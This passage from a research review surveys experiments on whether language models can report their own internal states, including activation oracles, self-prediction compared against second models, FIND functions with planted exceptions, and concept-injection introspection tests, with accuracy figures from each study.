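Bauer and colleagues also trained a model that received all the preceding text but no activations. It did about as well as the oracles, though they ran this comparison early in the project and don't regard it as strong evidence. A tie is unsurprising here, as it was in feature extraction, because both models start as copies of the target. But when the target is given extra training on planted facts, a copy without that training can't reproduce what the target learned, which is a good reason to keep such tests even if the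 facts are artificial.

The new oracles still often invent details. One remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep an answer only if the attempts agree. On Taboo, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues required at least eight of ten attempts to agree, 19.4% of the cases remained, and the oracle was right on 94.3% of those. Filtering works well here because wrong guesses at a secret word vary. It would probably not catch the error in PersonaQA-Shuffled, where a verbalizer that associates the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan could give the same wrong answer ten times.

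### Functions with exceptions in FIND

Experimenters can also plant exceptions to general knowledge in a system's behaviour, without using activations. Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues (2023) built *FIND*, a set of more than 2,000 small functions with known rules, and asked language models to describe the functions. One function returns a country's capital, but returns "undefined" for countries in Asia. A language model, Vicuna-13B, produces the outputs by following instructions that the model describing the function can't see.

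Such functions depart from common knowledge without contradicting it, because they leave out the capital of Japan instead of giving a false one. They can still mislead an explainer that gets Berlin for Germany, recognises the pattern and stops testing. Schwettmann and colleagues found that language models may miss such small exceptions. The weaker Llama 2 models often invented a function's outputs without running it.

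The scoring is lenient towards descriptions that miss the exception. A judge reads the description and picks the matching input and output from three candidates, and only two of the ten test items for such a function come from the exceptional region. The description "gives the capital of a country", with no mention of Asia, can therefore fit eight of the ten. GPT-4 scored between 0.74 and 0.92 on functions based on real-world facts, depending on whether it chose its own inputs, received examples, or did both. A score of 0.8 could hide the error that the exception was meant to expose. A function that swapped the capitals of neighbouring countries would be a harder test, and closer to PersonaQA-Shuffled.

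### Do planted facts resemble natural knowledge?

Language models learn most facts from scattered mentions in varied texts, often together with related facts. PersonaQA's targets learn from many repetitions of the same few facts. Li and colleagues trained on 500 texts about each person ten times over, so a person's favourite sport appeared about 5,000 times in training. In *Activation Oracles* it appeared about 1,500 times. Yet these facts have few connections to anything else, and the drop from 80% to 55% when the question changes to yes/no suggests that the models learned a way of completing biographies as much as a fact about a person.

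If so, failure on PersonaQA is weak evidence about whether a verbalizer could read the target's knowledge that Paris is in France. A naturally learned fact may be easier to find in the activations because the target uses it in many contexts.

The bias can also go the other way. Narrow training may leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, which would make planted knowledge easier to read than natural knowledge. To limit this effect, *Activation Oracles* mixes ordinary conversations into the training of several targets, up to 90% of the data for Taboo. The paper still cautions that its targets differ from the original models in only a few respects, while training a real product changes many things at once.

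Li and colleagues suggest a more natural alternative, using facts that one model lacks because its training data end earlier. A verbalizer from 2024 could be tested on a target trained on news from 2025. This keeps the main advantage of invented people, that the answers aren't in the verbalizer's training data, and the target learns them through ordinary training. But models trained at different times usually differ in other ways, and Li and colleagues' attempt to use Ministral to interpret Llama 3's activations shows how badly a verbalizer can do on a different model. Training one model further on a year of ordinary news, and using the earlier copy as the verbalizer, would avoid most of this problem. Some events are predictable, so the test would also need a control in which the verbalizer answers without activations.

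## Comparing a model's reports about itself with another model's predictions

When a model answers questions about itself, the target and the explainer are the same network, so experimenters can't give facts to one and withhold them from the other, as Li and colleagues did with their invented people. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) uses a different control, a second model trained on the first model's answers. If the second model predicts the first as well as the first predicts itself, the self-predictions may rest only on observed behaviour. This is a harder comparison than the swapped explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which came from models that had not been trained on the target's answers.

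### The second letter of an answer

Suppose a model continues the prompt "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the experimenters quote the prompt and ask the model what the second character of its response would be. The right answer is "u", but it would be "v" for a model that continues with "Everest". The answer depends on the model rather than on facts about geography, and the experimenters can check it by giving the model the original prompt.

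The questions are about a property of the model's response because a model could produce the response itself by ignoring the hypothetical wording and continuing the sentence. Some are about a letter in the response. Others are about whether the next number the model would give in a sequence is even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning, so it can't first write a response such as "Fuji" and then read off the letter.

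Some of the underlying questions are objective, such as one about the source of oxygen in photosynthesis. Knowledge of biology is often enough to guess the target's choice, but the second model has that knowledge too. The comparison therefore controls for world knowledge even where the questions don't exclude it.

Binder and colleagues trained each target on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained the second model on the same number and mix of examples of the target's behaviour. They then tested both models on the same properties, using six datasets that neither had seen in this training. For instance, a model might learn to predict the second character of Wikipedia completions and then be tested on lists of animals.

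| Target | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each of these models predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, which wouldn't happen if one were simply better at such questions. More training data probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped rising after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2%. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself. Training was also necessary, because before it GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 32.6% of the time, only slightly better than always guessing the most common answer.

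Llama also learned to predict the probabilities of its answers more accurately, even though its training examples gave only its most likely answer. For example, if a model would name a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter with a probability of 70%. On a test of this kind, the average error in Llama's probabilities fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after training on its own answers, compared with 21.3 after cross-prediction training.

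In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour of the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new training data contained no hypothetical questions. This training also changed GPT-4o's answers to other prompts. Where an answer had changed, GPT-4o's self-predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised a description of itself should have kept predicting its old answers.

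### Where the advantage disappeared

The models could not predict properties of longer responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Self-prediction training also did not consistently improve their performance on most other tests of self-knowledge.

On a more practical question, whether hints or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answer, Llama did no better than GPT-4o. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, where guessing would score 50%. Llama's tendency to give way was evidently regular enough for GPT-4o to learn it from examples.

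Binder and colleagues suggest that the successes come from *self-simulation*, in which the network internally works out the answer it would give and then extracts the property. That would explain why a single word is easier than a story. But anyone can find the second letter by giving the model the sentence, so the target's advantage shows that it used more than the examples of its behaviour, not that it had privileged information.

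### When similarity looks like self-knowledge

A model could have an advantage in predicting its own behavior simply because it is more similar to itself than to any other model. Suppose developers train a network twice from different random initial weights. The second network has no access to the first one's activations, but it may continue most sentences in the same way. It could then predict the first network much better than GPT-4o predicts Llama, just by using its own responses as the predictions.

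Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models of varying similarity. They used 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, including near twins that differ only in their random starting numbers. For each pair of sentences, they measured a model's preference in two ways. The *direct* preference is

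log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2),

where *P* is the probability that the model assigns to the text. The *prompted* preference comes from asking the model, for example, which sentence is better English. If a model has special access to its own preferences, its prompted answers should match its own direct preferences better than those of a near twin.

The grammar test used 294 sentence pairs, chosen from 1,048 because at least 5% of the models disagreed about them. The prompted answers correlated only weakly with direct preferences, never above 0.25 even within one model. Correlations with a near twin or another model from the same family did not differ significantly from those within a model, and correlations with unrelated models were only 0.03 lower.

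Song and colleagues then tested whether being the same model adds anything beyond similarity. In simplified form, their regression is

*r*(A's prompted answers, B's direct preferences) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × similarity(A, B) + *b*₂ × [A is B],

where similarity is the correlation between the two models' direct preferences, and the bracket is 1 for a model paired with itself and 0 otherwise. They reasoned that introspection would make *b*₂ positive. It was not. Relative to what similarity predicted, pairs of unrelated models and pairs from the same family had correlations about 0.05 higher than models paired with themselves.

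A second experiment on word prediction gave the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no correct continuation, so models could not agree on them merely by all getting the right answer.

However, the regression could miss a simple kind of self-knowledge. Suppose a model's prompted answers are copies of its own direct preferences with random noise added, and the two correlate at 0.20. If another model's direct preferences correlate at 0.60 with the first model's, they will correlate with the prompted answers at 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. The similarity between the models explains the whole drop from 0.20 to 0.12, so *b*₂ is zero even though the answers came from the model's own preferences. The small drop of 0.03 for unrelated models is better evidence against self-knowledge, because copying should produce a larger drop unless those models have very similar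 preferences. The prompted answers probably reflect mostly knowledge that models share.

These results don't directly contradict *Looking Inward*, whose models also did poorly before training. Song and colleagues point out that Binder and colleagues trained their models for the task and did not control for similarity between models. A study could combine the two designs by training a model nearly identical to the target on the target's answers and checking whether the target still predicts itself better.

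### Reports that an outsider could make

Song's other paper, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025, with Lederman and colleagues), argues that the "lightweight" definition of introspection proposed in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) is too easy to satisfy. Under that definition, a self-report must give insight into a model's workings on the basis of its internal activity at the time. If an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and later shows them the thermometer, the person can correctly report a fever, but anyone else could read the thermometer too. The paper proposes that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

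By that standard, even the success in *Looking Inward* is doubtful, because giving a model a short prompt takes about as much computation as asking it what it would answer. Song and colleagues still cite that work as evidence of privileged access.

In their own experiments, they asked models to report their *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model's next word is chosen. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after being asked for a crazy sentence and "low" after being asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. In the second experiment, other models judged the same sentences. The model that had written a sentence was no more accurate than the others, and none did better than chance.

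However, temperature is a poor test of whether a model can access its activations. Software normally applies temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so the activations behind a word contain no record of it. The only likely advantage of the model that wrote the text is that it can tell which of the chosen words it had considered improbable. The null result shows that these models guessed from the style of the text, but it provides little evidence about their access to states that the activations do represent.

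### Second models in 2026

Newer studies disagree about whether the target model has an advantage in predicting its own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would show certain behaviours. When they saw a record of their own behaviour, the average correlation between their predictions and the results was 0.19. When Claude Sonnet 4 predicted their behaviour from the same records, it reached 0.28. Claude Sonnet 4 may be better at analysing records, but the models also predicted their own behaviour no better from their own records than from another model's.

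Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used behaviour found in ordinary conversations. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a small computer function returns. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 responses. They then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour, and this training improved predictions even on prompts from a new source. Karvonen and colleagues don't take the improvement as a sign of privileged access, and the training may have taught the models how language models in general respond to edits.

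The same study found that activation oracles and two other tools for reading activations did not help a predictor that already had the conversation. The tools' output usually included references to both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion to *Strangers to Themselves*. It claims from its own benchmark that leading models have privileged access to how they will behave, although the ability does not transfer easily between tasks. Self-simulation might explain part of the disagreement, since a network may be able to work out its next word internally, but probably not how often it would behave in a certain way across many situations.

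### Inserting a concept into the activations

A target's advantage over a second model can always prompt the objection that a more similar or better-trained rival would have matched it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoids the need for a rival by changing the target's internal state and asking whether it notices. The procedure has three steps:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record its activation just before it replies. Subtract the average activation for other words. The remainder, *v*, represents the concept.
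2. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. As the model reads the question and replies, add the concept to its activations at one layer: *h* ← *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength.

The text is the same whether or not the researchers insert a concept, and nothing in it suggests "bread". A second model that reads only the text could therefore only guess, even with world knowledge. To succeed, the target must say that it detects a thought before mentioning the concept, name the concept correctly and remain coherent.

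Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and less often at other settings. The ordinary Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion, which suggests a true false-alarm rate below about 3%. In one odd failure after the insertion of "ocean", the reply denied any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. The table gives the highest rate at any layer, averaged over strengths and excluding incoherent replies.

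| Model | Reports an insertion | Also names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The models detected an insertion far more often than they could identify the inserted concept. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is.

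### What the model might be noticing

Correctly naming the added concept is the weaker evidence, because adding "bread" to a model's activations makes it more likely to say "bread" whatever the question. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that process images and text. Of the models that could be compared, only Gemma 3 27B named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts than this effect alone would produce. It gave three false alarms in 972 trials.

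Detection has a different problem, since an insertion might make the model say yes more often. Lindsey found no such effect on unrelated questions whose answer is no. But Lederman and Mahowald used questions closer to the original and found that, at many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an insertion in *another* model as in itself. Even at a layer where it distinguished the two, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. It reported insertions more often than it made such false claims at that layer, so a tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain its reports.

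Trials without an insertion are essential for measuring false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, before it was trained as an assistant, claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials with an insertion and 42% without one. In the OLMo model, false alarms fell to about zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. That training may also hide some of the ability to detect insertions. When the researchers removed the part of Gemma's activations associated with refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

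A model might also notice any unusual state, whatever its source. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by adding trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When the experimenters offered "manipulated text" as a third answer, the models still couldn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of manipulation.

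This undermines the claim that the models specifically recognise interference with their activations. They may still have access to their internal states, because a strange prompt also changes those states, and a model could notice a change without knowing its cause. Lindsey also found that Claude models could copy a sentence correctly while reporting a concept inserted into their activations over the same words, which suggests that they can to some extent distinguish the inserted concept from the text.

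Detecting an insertion may be easy, however. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations of one sentence out of nine and asked OLMo 3 32B which it was. The model was right 89.6% of the time when the disturbance was at the first layer, but only 37.7% when it was at the seventh. A linear probe on the activations was right 99.1% of the time for first-layer disturbances. Even in an untrained network with random weights, a probe reached 37%, compared with 11% for guessing. A large disturbance is evidently easy to detect, so a model that reports one may still be unable to report anything subtler.

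### From inserted states to ordinary ones

The designs rule out different explanations. The answer to a model-specific question may still be easy to learn from the target's past behaviour, as it was when Llama gave way under pressure. If the target beats a second model trained on that behaviour, such learning is a less likely explanation, but similarity is still a possible one. Inserting a concept rules out both explanations because the experimenters choose the answer and the text doesn't reveal it.

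Inserting a concept creates an artificial state, and Lindsey acknowledges that models never face such insertions in training or normal use. A model that notices a foreign "bread" pattern may still be unable to say why it recommended a medicine, because nothing unusual happened when it did. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that parts of the network that help detect anomalies also help report signals that arise naturally, which is some evidence that the two abilities are connected. But it leaves open whether the model has privileged access to those signals, and suggests testing this by training a different explainer to predict the target's responses.

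Experimenters could also make the comparison with a second model more demanding by inserting a concept that changes some of the target's later decisions and asking the target which ones will change. They would tell the second model which concept they had inserted and train it on examples of the effects. If the target still predicted the changes better, neither the text nor knowledge of the inserted concept would explain its advantage. The second model would need to be nearly identical to the target, since otherwise differences between the models could again explain the result.
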